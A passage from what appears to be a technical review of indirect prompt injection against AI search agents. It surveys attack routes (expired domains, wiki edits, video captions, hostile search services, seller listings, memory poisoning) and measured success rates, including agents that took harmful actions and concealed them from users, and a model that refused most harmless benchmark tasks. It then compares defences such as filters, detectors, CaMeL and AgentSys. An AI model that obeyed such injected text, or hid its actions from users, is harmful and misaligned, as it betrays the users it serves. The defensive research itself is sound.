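| Web page | A site that ranks well, or a comment or listing on someone else's | Snippet, extract or full page | Observed on thousands of pages |
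| Expired domain | The fee to register it | The same | Researchers found domains for sale, and report takeovers |
| Encyclopedia article | An edit that lasts until an agent reads it | Snippet or article | Inferred from how Wikipedia works |
| Video title or description | An upload that matches the query | The search result itself | Inferred from how YouTube's search works |
| Captions | The same, and an agent that fetches the transcript | Transcript | Inferred |
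| On-screen text | An agent that looks at frames | Images | Demonstrated with screenshots, not with video |
| Hostile search service | Control of the service | Any field in the response | Inferred from attacks by other tool providers |

A page can keep its place in a search index after its owner stops paying for the domain, so an attacker who registers the domain next inherits the ranking without having to build up a site. Lagonsin (2026), in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites*, reports that AIR Research Lab, part of a security company, checked about 2,000 plausible agent queries, covering roughly 6,500 sites. The lab found 36 sites that still appeared in results although anyone could register their domains. Some had names that resembled well-known programming help sites. The lab described the takeover as a scenario, and Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём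 помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it"), noted in October that nobody had proved any mass break-ins. A month later, AIR included re-registered domains among the kinds of attack it had found in search results.

An attacker who edits Wikipedia doesn't have to build up a ranking either, but has to get past the editors. Wikipedia's search index lags slightly behind edits, so text that editors remove quickly may never reach search snippets, but an agent that opens the article gets the current version. If agents open an article 20 times an hour and an injection lasts 15 minutes, it will be read about five times. A copy in a web search engine's cache could last longer than the injection stays on Wikipedia.

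The easiest places to put instructions in a video are its title and description, because YouTube's search returns both. The description has much more room for them than the title. Instructions in the captions reach an agent only if it fetches the transcript, but a viewer who keeps captions off would never see them. Text in the picture can reach only a model that accepts images. In the competition described below, agents that operate a computer through screenshots obeyed text they saw in them, so text in video frames could plausibly work the same way. Unit 42's notice also includes an instruction to agents not to extract text from the images on its page.

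A hostile search service would be the hardest to deal with, because it can alter every field and doesn't have to get a page ranked highly for the agent to see it. It could return accurate results for most queries and add an instruction only when a query mentioned a bank. It could also put a trusted publisher's name on a planted page, or write the instruction into a status note, where an agent expects advice on what to do next. The closest known case is a malicious tool provider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes servers that offer tools to agents and hide instructions in the tools' descriptions to extract private data.

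A seller who controls only its own product listing has much less power than a search service, but can still use the listing to steer an agent. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller added directions for the agent to the text about one of three options, leaving the facts about all three unchanged. The directions told the agent to keep the seller's option in focus, connect it to whatever the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The seller itself knew nothing about the user. With GPT-5 as the agent, the share of cases in which the user chose the seller's option rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The users were language models, so the figures may not carry over to people. A user would find this kind of injection very hard to spot, because the agent's recommendation could be accurate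 and relevant in every detail.

### Injections already on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variants of "disregard earlier instructions". They found 27,860 matches in pages from 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Many came from tutorials, news articles and other harmless text, so two reviewers checked the matches, some of them in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

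Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. Most of these had little to do with theft:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for instance by making it output random numbers | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
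| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

One injection can have several aims, so the rows overlap. Many injections seem to come from site owners who resent AI crawlers. In the Common Crawl data, site operators added 80.6% of the injections, while comments and other user posts accounted for 1.8%. The wording is repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of cases.

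About half of the 15,387 injections are in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. A page reader that extracts only the visible text would never pass these to the model. But some readers process the page's code rather than its appearance, so they pass on text that a browser hides from people, such as tiny or colourless letters. Of the injections in ordinary page elements, only about 5% were visible to a person when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026. Another 59% were hidden, and most of the rest had disappeared.

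The injections tend to last. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy, so a page's age doesn't make it safe for an agent to read.

The chance that a search returns an injection can be higher or lower than the rate of one in 124,000 pages. Attackers raise it by working to make their pages rank for particular queries, but injections are rarer on the most popular sites, which lowers it. The count is also a minimum, because the phrase list misses unusual wording and most other languages, and because a site can show an injection only to AI agents and a clean page to Common Crawl.

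Google scanned Common Crawl too and had the same trouble with research papers and security articles that only discuss injections. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining injections included pranks, attempts to keep agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. A small number tried to make an AI system send private data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers had not yet used the advanced methods from recent research at scale. However, Google did not include social media, and it found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues.

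### How often do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model got each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

Models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they got plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% with the server's complete response. The code around a hidden sentence can reveal that it is hidden, but in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Search tools for agents usually return plain text, as KodeAgent's page reader does. Part of the gap arose because HTML and complete responses were too long for some models and caused errors in 20 to 26% of runs. However, if the sample included injections from HTTP headers, the plain-text version would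 have left them out, and the plain-text rate for injections that the models actually read would be above 3.9%.

Small models given plain text followed the injected instructions 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4 to 3.4% for the other groups. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and still followed it. A model has little chance to do harm when writing a summary, though, and most of these injections weren't written by skilled attackers.

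Dziemian and colleagues studied skilled attackers through a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The competition had a $40,000 prize pool, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent a harmless task, such as checking for urgent email, and let the attacker fill in one piece of the content the agent would read. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and give the user an answer that showed no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

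The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed sometimes. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents obeyed the injected instructions more often than these rates suggest, because an attack normally didn't count as a success if the agent mentioned the harmful action to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. On average, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents with ordinary tools, the group closest to a search agent, compared with 3.13% against agents that used a computer through screenshots and 2.51% against coding agents.

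The researchers consider their figures an upper bound for an attack in a single turn. The attackers could read the whole conversation in advance, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could try again as often as they liked. Someone who plants text on a website has none of these advantages. But the rates also count every failed draft, and an attacker needs only one draft that works. The researchers therefore took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models, on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and on a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. The table shows four of the results:

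| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded in the competition | Share of selected attacks that succeeded when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the competition | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

(Kimi K2 can't read images, so it skipped 230 of the attacks.)

Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, were the most dangerous. The 44 selected attacks of this kind succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a page could therefore test the text on a strong one first.

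A model's general ability poorly predicted its resistance. ASR correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The researchers thought each company's training methods mattered more. Employees of several of those companies co-wrote the paper, but participants saw only made-up names for the models.

All the models in the competition are now old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and has also opened a three-week public contest against the scaffolds that companies use in their products. The contest should be a better guide to real agents, because a scaffold can block a harmful call after the model writes it.

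### Two live scams

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two malicious campaigns found on the open web. In the first, attackers filled a fake documentation site for a Python library with search terms so that it would rank well when a developer, or a developer's agent, looked up an installation problem. Hidden text and machine-readable data on the page presented a $3 licence as the way to fix an error and gave a payment link.

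Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse and pay without a spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sealed environment. Two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash made the payment the page requested. Dong and colleagues, whose false pages included injections, also found large differences between models. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so they don't show that the page deceived any agent. The site also showed human visitors the same offer.

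In the second campaign, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling AI systems to rank it as the official address. No model accepted the fake site when the agent also had the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the context included other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake site was the only source. A second search service could help against this kind of attack, for instance if the encyclopedia's article on a company gives its official address.

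### WebSec: how often searches return malicious content

AIR Research Lab's WebSec Benchmark, published on 23 November 2026, comes closest to measuring retrieval. *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. AIR started from 8,684 recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed real software problems, chose the 850 with the most searching, and wrote 50 plausible searches for each. It sent 4,719 queries to eight search services, including Brave, Tavily, Exa and Perplexity, and checked more than 282,000 results. It also fetched each page twice, once as an agent and once as a browser, to catch sites that show different content to agents and browsers.

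All eight services returned content already known to be malicious, in 0.8 to 2.2% of searches depending on the service. This happened in 534 searches in total, which is 1.4% of 37,752 if every query went to every service. None of the queries mentioned anything malicious. Luo and colleagues had earlier found that seven AI search products gave users malicious links even in response to harmless questions.

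AIR's rates count more than injections, because its categories also include fake pages for software packages with slightly misspelled names, which can harm an agent or a person without containing any instructions for AI. One malicious page ranked first for queries about a cryptocurrency project and led to ordinary malware. Multiplying 1.4% by a success rate from Gray Swan's competition would therefore be wrong. Coding queries may also attract more malicious pages than questions about knots, since programmers install what they find. AIR belongs to a security company, which benefits if search results look dangerous, and it has not released its queries or its scanner, so nobody else can repeat the test. Faisal also doesn't explain how 850 sessions with 50 searches each became 4,719 queries.

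Even a low rate adds up over many searches. If each search has a probability *p* of returning malicious content, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* searches does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1.4% per search, 50 searches give 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. The table uses AIR's lowest, average and highest rates:

| Rate per search | 10 searches | 50 searches | 200 searches |
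|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8% | 33% | 80% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| 2.2% | 20% | 67% | 99% |

An agent can need ten or more searches to answer one comparison question, so it could reach 50 searches after about five of these questions. But its searches are not independent. Several queries about the same software library tend to return the same pages, so malicious results come in clusters. If all 50 searches returned identical results, the chance of seeing a malicious page would still be only 1.4%, although an unlucky agent would see that page 50 times. The true figure is probably well below 51% for one long task, and should be closer to it for 50 unrelated questions. The table covers only exposures, and in most of them the agent may never open the page or follow its instructions.

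### Injections in saved memory

If an agent has no memory, an injection normally stops affecting it when the conversation ends. But many agents save notes for later conversations, such as a user's preferences or what they learned from an earlier task. An injection can tell the agent to save a note chosen by the attacker. The scaffold later loads the note into a new context, perhaps for an unrelated question. By then, the page may be gone, and the note may not record where it came from. The note looks like something the user or the agent wrote, so the model has fewer signs that it is untrustworthy than it had with the page.

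The risk from injected instructions can grow over time if an agent saves notes. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each day of saving a malicious note, and nobody ever deletes one. After 250 days, it has a 22% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰) of having at least one. An agent with no memory would still have a 0.1% chance of being influenced by an injection that day.

Chu warns that a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. He lists this as a production incident but cites no specific case. In MINJA, one of the experiments he surveys, attackers got malicious entries into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. Another found that such entries can redirect the agent in later tasks. But MINJA's attackers queried the agent directly, so its success rate doesn't apply to text on a web page, which the agent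 must first find and then decide to save. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, includes poisoned memory among four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within ten days in July 2026.

No one knows how long such notes last in practice. None of the benchmarks among the 116 papers in Chu's survey tests attacks that carry over between sessions. An agent that passes every test described above could still save a malicious note and act on it in a later session.

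## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can avoid risky sources and filter results to lower the chance that an injection reaches the model. Marking retrieved text and training the model lower the chance that it follows an injection, and limiting the agent's actions reduces the harm if it does. False claims are harder to stop because they can mislead the user without the agent doing anything harmful.

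Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, compared several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office systems. Every row uses the same model, GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as untrusted | 35.22% | 59.85% |
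| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | 14.69% | 63.23% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that a detector flags | 0.85% | 43.33% |
| Tool filter | Leaves the agent only the tools the request seems to need | 8.34% | 61.53% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against written rules | 7.17% | 63.42% |
| AgentSys | Has a separate agent read the text and return only the requested fields | 0.78% | 64.36% |
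| CaMeL | Plans every step before reading any retrieved text | 0.00% | 29.97% |

GPT-4o-mini is now old. Wen and colleagues developed AgentSys, the defence with the best balance. Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks like this one often fail against attackers who revise their text after each failed attempt.

### Restricting the sources

The simplest defence is to avoid places where attackers can easily publish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools let a developer list allowed or blocked sites. A block list stops only sites that someone has reported, while an allow list also keeps out malicious sites that nobody has discovered yet. Checking an address against a list takes almost no time and needs no model, but somebody has to maintain the list.

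The evidence for allow lists is indirect. Site operators, not users, had placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their web archive, so a list of trustworthy operators would have excluded most of them. But it would not stop a malicious user from planting an injection on a trustworthy site. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who plants instructions in a product description. A list that includes a large shop lets in whatever the shop's sellers write.

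A stricter defence for a hybrid search tool is to search only the encyclopedia. Attackers then have to get their text past Wikipedia's editors, which reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

An agent that can search only the encyclopedia loses coverage. It would find the bowline's history, but not the BMC's advice about stopper knots or a video of someone tying the knot. In Yeo and colleagues' tests, searching only Wikipedia paragraphs also did worse than using a router that could choose tables, images and videos. An encyclopedia-only setting makes most sense for an agent that answers simple factual questions and has access to something valuable, such as a bank account.

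### SearchInject: filtering by rank and wording

A filter checks the results before the scaffold adds them to the context. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built one that looks for signs that someone wrote a page to rank well and signs that the page contains instructions. It gives each page a risk score:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here *r* is the search engine's relevance score for the page, *a* measures signs of manipulation, such as repeated search terms or copied text, and *i* estimates how much the wording resembles an instruction. The products *ar* and *ir* let *a* and *i* count differently for pages that rank highly. The filter learns *b* and the β weights from examples, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

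The filter works down the top 100 results, skips every page that scores above a threshold, and stops when it has accepted ten, so the agent still gets a full list. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would remove no more than 0.5% of clean results on a separate set of queries.

They then tested it with 300 new queries on a collection of 5,183 science abstracts. For each query, they planted a page in four ways. They filled its title with search terms, opened it with a summary written for the query (a "doorway" page), copied a relevant abstract and added an instruction, or put search terms in hidden fields. The table shows how often the planted page reached the top ten:

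| Search method | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.9408 | 0.1583 |
| Latent semantic analysis, an early form of vector search | 0.8450 | 0.1375 |
| Both combined | 0.9158 | 0.1508 |

The filter hardly affected ordinary searches. On a copy of the collection without planted pages, NDCG@10 fell by at most 0.0018.

The test was easier than real use in one important way, because Zhou and colleagues had used all four kinds of planted page while developing the filter. Only the queries and the types of instruction were new. An attacker who finds a fifth way to make a page rank might do much better. Even among these four kinds, doorway pages still reached the top ten in 23% of cases with keyword search, compared with 8% for pages with stuffed titles. The filter also removed 0.59 to 0.65% of clean results, slightly more than intended.

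The study shows that the filter reduced exposure to injections, but not that it reduced successful attacks. In a follow-up with two small models, the researchers could not confirm that either model obeyed any of 104 injections, even without the filter, so they could not measure whether the filter made attacks less successful.

### Why most removed pages are harmless

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 search results are hostile, and that a filter catches 83 of them, in line with the drop in exposure that SearchInject achieved. If it also removes 0.5% of the 99,900 clean results, it removes about 500 of those. Only

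83 / (83 + 500) ≈ 14%

of the removed pages are hostile. In general, if *h* is the share of results that are hostile, *t* the share of hostile results the filter catches, and *f* the share of clean results it removes, then the hostile share of removed pages is

h · t / (h · t + (1 − h) · f)

The figure drops to 11% at the highest false-removal rate in the test, 0.65%. If only 10 of the 100,000 results are hostile, it drops to less than 2%, even at the intended false-removal rate of 0.5%.

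The filter is still useful because it reduces the share of hostile results from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,800 while removing only one clean result in 200. But a page's removal is weak evidence that it is hostile, so the tool shouldn't block the publisher or alarm the user because of it.

Some publishers may also lose more pages than others. Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average loss can hide a filter that repeatedly removes one publisher's pages. A site that teaches knots is full of commands such as "pass the end through the loop", so a filter that looks for instructions might remove its pages more often than a newspaper's.

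Perplexity, an AI search company, has seen the same problem in real use. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,092,957 different pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. All of them had been flagged by the agent's detector or contained suspicious phrases. Three models checked each page, and a majority confirmed an injection in only 58,036 of them, or 5.3%.

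### BrowseSafe: small detectors and large ones

The original BrowseSafe detector is an open model with 30 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial web pages. It caught 84.1% of the attacks in their test, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained an attack. It took less than a second, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds and had a lower F1 score (0.863 at best, against 0.904 for BrowseSafe).

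The 97.8% figure is so high partly because about half of the test pages were hostile. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, as in the example above, only about 5% of the pages flagged by the same detector would contain an attack. When the researchers tested a version of the detector on attack placements missing from its training data, its F1 score also fell, to 0.788.

Chen and colleagues kept 6,488 of the artificial attacks and added 32,187 pages with injections found on real websites. Each attacked page in their benchmark has a clean copy that is identical except for the injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or layout. They trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller detector with 0.8 billion parameters, to score the attacked copy higher than the clean one.

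The next table applies their results to the earlier example of 100 hostile pages among 100,000:

| Detector and page format | Hostile pages caught, of 100 | Clean pages flagged, of 99,900 | Hostile share of flagged pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 98 | 1,349 | 6.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | 94 | 7,393 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Markdown | about 77 | 3,766 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Markdown | 97 | 15,085 | 0.6% |

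BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flags 7.4% of clean pages in Markdown, a plain-text format close to what many search tools return. At that rate, a list of ten clean results has a 54% chance of losing at least one. The clean test pages are copies of pages that had contained injections, so they may not be typical of search results. The comparison also favours BrowseSafe-Guard, which was trained on pages from the same benchmark.

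Price is the clearest advantage of a small detector. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the strongest general models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. Anthropic charges one cent for a search. Checking 15 results would add less than a third of a cent with BrowseSafe-Guard and at least 28 cents with the general models.

A hybrid tool that passes video frames to the model also needs to check text inside images. The closest evidence comes from screenshots of web pages. A second version of BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 score of 0.933 on these, compared with 0.787 for the best of four general models. This version of BrowseSafe-Guard also flagged 6% of clean pages.

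Zhang and colleagues recommend scanning the raw text instead of a model's summary of it, because an injection may already have influenced the summary. When their system blocks a page, it gives the agent a notice that explains what happened without quoting the attack. A hybrid tool could put this notice in the service's status field, so the agent doesn't mistake a removed result for an empty search.

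None of these detectors checks whether a page is true. A page can make a dangerously false claim, such as that climbers never need a stopper knot, without containing an injection. In SafeSearch, a screening model caught fewer than half of the false pages, which covered misinformation and advertising as well as injections.

### Marking untrusted text

Another defence leaves the text in the context and tells the model not to trust it. Spotlighting puts markers around retrieved text or encodes it in an unusual way, so that the model can detect where it begins and ends. Sandwiching puts the user's request after the retrieved text, so that an injection isn't the last thing the model reads. Neither method needs training or another model, and the extra text is short.

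Results vary widely by defence and by model. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, sandwiching halved the attack success rate, while spotlighting raised it slightly. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety reminder added to every tool result in difficult AgentDojo cases. The reminder cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, but only from 47.2% to 18.2% on Qwen3-8B. On the smallest of the six models, the rate rose slightly. A developer therefore has to test the wording on the model the agent will use.

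In SafeSearch, reminding the agent that websites may be unreliable helped little. The result may differ from AgentDojo's because AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent act outside the user's task, while many of SafeSearch's pages only make false claims. A model can follow a rule against obeying instructions in retrieved text and still believe a false claim in that text.

### Training a model to rank instructions

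A model can also learn during training to rank instructions by their source. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, such as a user's request for a summary and a sentence in the document that asks for something else. The training rewards answers that follow the developer or user and treat the document only as information. OpenAI researchers called this ranking an "instruction hierarchy" in 2024. This defence adds little or no delay when the agent runs, but few developers of search tools can train the model themselves.

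Recent models resist simple attacks well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. With no outside defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% on GPT-5.5. These models differ in much more than how they learned to rank instructions, so that training can't explain the whole gap. A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time, but the model completed just 28% of the harmless tasks and may have been unable to carry out many of the attacks.

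Training can also make a model too cautious. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect the model recognised features of a well-known security benchmark, so the refusal rate may be much lower in ordinary use.

A model may follow an injection even if it can correctly classify it as an attack. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages in two separate tests, once to classify and once to use in a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. A separate screening call to the same model would therefore have caught about three-quarters of the injections it followed.

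### Detecting an injection in the model's hidden states

Dong and colleagues looked for the same gap inside the model. As a model reads its context, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took one of these lists just before the model began to write, and trained a simple detector, or probe, to calculate

p = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and *p* is the estimated probability that the latest tool result contains an injection.

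The researchers tested probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using tasks, attacks and developer instructions that were not in the training data. The AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen step with an injection higher than a randomly chosen step without one, ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Guessing would score 0.5. The results are slightly optimistic because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test data. A probe trained on only 256 examples still reached 0.909.

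The models therefore contain information about the attack that they often fail to use. When Dong and colleagues read one model's reasoning after the probe had detected an injection, they found two main kinds of failure. The model either never discussed the risk, or discussed it and then acted as if it hadn't.

Their defence connects the probe to the reasoning. When *p* is above 0.5, the scaffold begins the model's reasoning with a short prepared passage about not following injected instructions, and does the same for the next three turns. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of harmless tasks completed:

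| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% / 65.6% | 34.6% / 92.4% | 44.0% / 70.6% |
| Prepared reasoning on every turn | 3.6% / 54.3% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 7.0% / 56.0% |
| Prepared reasoning when the probe detects an injection | 2.9% / 69.1% | 0.0% / 89.7% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

Using the passage only when needed preserved most of the models' usefulness. A false alarm also does less harm than with a filter, because the agent keeps the page and only does some unnecessary reasoning. The base rate therefore matters less.

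Developers who use a closed model can't see its hidden states, but a small open model might do the detection for them. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B read records of other models' work, a probe on its hidden states did about as well as those models' own probes. But the probes were trained to recognise injections, and a false claim about a knot may not leave a similar trace.

### Permissions and user approval

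Detection makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable when an agent has access to email, banking or company systems. Limited permissions let the scaffold refuse a harmful call even after the model has written it.

The strictest limit is to leave out a tool. If the agent needs the tool, the developer can restrict how it works, for example by allowing email only to people in the user's address book. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, removing unneeded tools and checking tool calls against rules each cut the attack success rate by about three-quarters, with little loss of usefulness. Progent, the system that checks calls, used about three times as many tokens as an agent with no defence.

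An attacker can still misuse a permitted action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injection can leak private data in a message that looks normal. A developer could reduce the risk of leaks through web addresses by letting the agent open only addresses that a search has returned, because the agent could not then add private text to them.

Permission rules don't stop false answers, because the user wants the agent to write an answer. Suppose an agent reads on a page that a bowline needs no backup knot, and repeats this to the user. Its rules allow it to search, read and answer. A rule can check the recipient of an email or the size of a payment, but rejecting the false advice would require knowledge of climbing.

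It is also easier to change an agent's answer than to make it take an action. When Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its injections, it succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 81% of cases where the goal was only to change the answer, and in 29% where the goal was an action such as sending a message or altering a file. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 41% and 8%.

The scaffold can ask the user before taking an action with serious consequences. *The Agentic Trap* (Soroko, 2026) recommends this for critical actions and calls the added friction a necessary drawback, but offers no measurements. The request has to show the details that an attacker would change, such as an email's recipient and text. Frequent requests make an agent much less convenient, so it makes sense to save them for actions that are hard to undo.

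### CaMeL: planning before reading

Another defence separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A planner sees the user's request but no retrieved text, and writes a short program that specifies every step. A reader with no tools processes the retrieved text. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

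Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the BMC's advice on bowlines and email it to a friend called Anna. In simplified form, the planner might write:

```
page = search("BMC bowline climbing advice")
advice = read(page, "What does the BMC advise?")
send_email(to="Anna", text=advice)
```

An injection on the page can change `advice`, because the reader processes the page, but it can't add a fourth line to the program or change the recipient. The planner wrote the program before the search and never receives the result. If the page contains false advice, CaMeL will still send it to Anna.

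Some programs have to take a recipient or a payment amount from retrieved text, which gives an attacker another way to attack. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value, listing where the value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the developer's rules. A rule could, for example, forbid payments to an account number that came from a web page.

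In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, giving each agent its own CaMeL system reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The researchers had set no rules about data, so this reduction came from the separate planning alone. GPT-5.5 gained nothing because no attack had succeeded against it without CaMeL. One of the researchers also helped to create CaMeL.

In each of the few remaining attacks, one agent read a hostile page and put some of its text into a request to another agent, whose planner then treated the request as the user's own. This could happen in any search system where one agent gives work to others. A modified version of CaMeL stopped all the attacks by sending retrieved text through a separate channel that the second planner can't read.

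Estimates of the loss in performance differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but Wen and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the share of harmless tasks completed by more than half and used over seven times as many tokens. They used GPT-4o-mini, which may be too weak to write good programs in advance. On a benchmark about industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

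Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to write the whole program before any results came back. This is a serious drawback for search, where one result often suggests the next query. In the bowline example, the agent searched for stopper knots only after reading about them. A CaMeL program can search for a term that the reader finds, but only if the planner included that step from the start. The planner also needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance, so a hybrid search tool would have to describe its response fields as carefully as its request fields.

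### AgentSys: returning only the requested fields

AgentSys lets the main agent keep making decisions as it works. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and fills in the fields. The main agent never receives the original text, and the scaffold discards the worker's context afterwards.

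This also stops an injection from staying in the context and influencing every later step. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, injections succeeded 61% of the time when they were in the first result and 6% when they were in the third.

A worker can call other tools if it needs more information. Before any call that could change something, such as sending a message, a checking model compares the call with the user's request. The checker sees the list of earlier calls but none of the retrieved text, so injected instructions can't reach it directly. If it rejects the call, another model strips the retrieved text of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a limited number of times.

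The separation alone prevented most of the successful attacks, reducing the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 63.54% to 56.10%. With the checker and the cleaning step added, the attack success rate was 0.78% and the agent completed 64.36% of harmless tasks, about the same as with no defence. This combination used roughly four times as many tokens. On a second benchmark, 4.25% of attacks still succeeded.

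The protection the fields give depends on what they can hold. If the main agent asks only whether the BMC requires a stopper knot, yes or no, a hostile page can cause a wrong answer but can't pass a command to the main agent. If it asks for the BMC's advice in a sentence, the worker might copy an injection into that sentence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that an agent exploring an unfamiliar subject may not know which fields to request. Many questions people ask a search agent need an explanation, so a hybrid tool would often have to return text.
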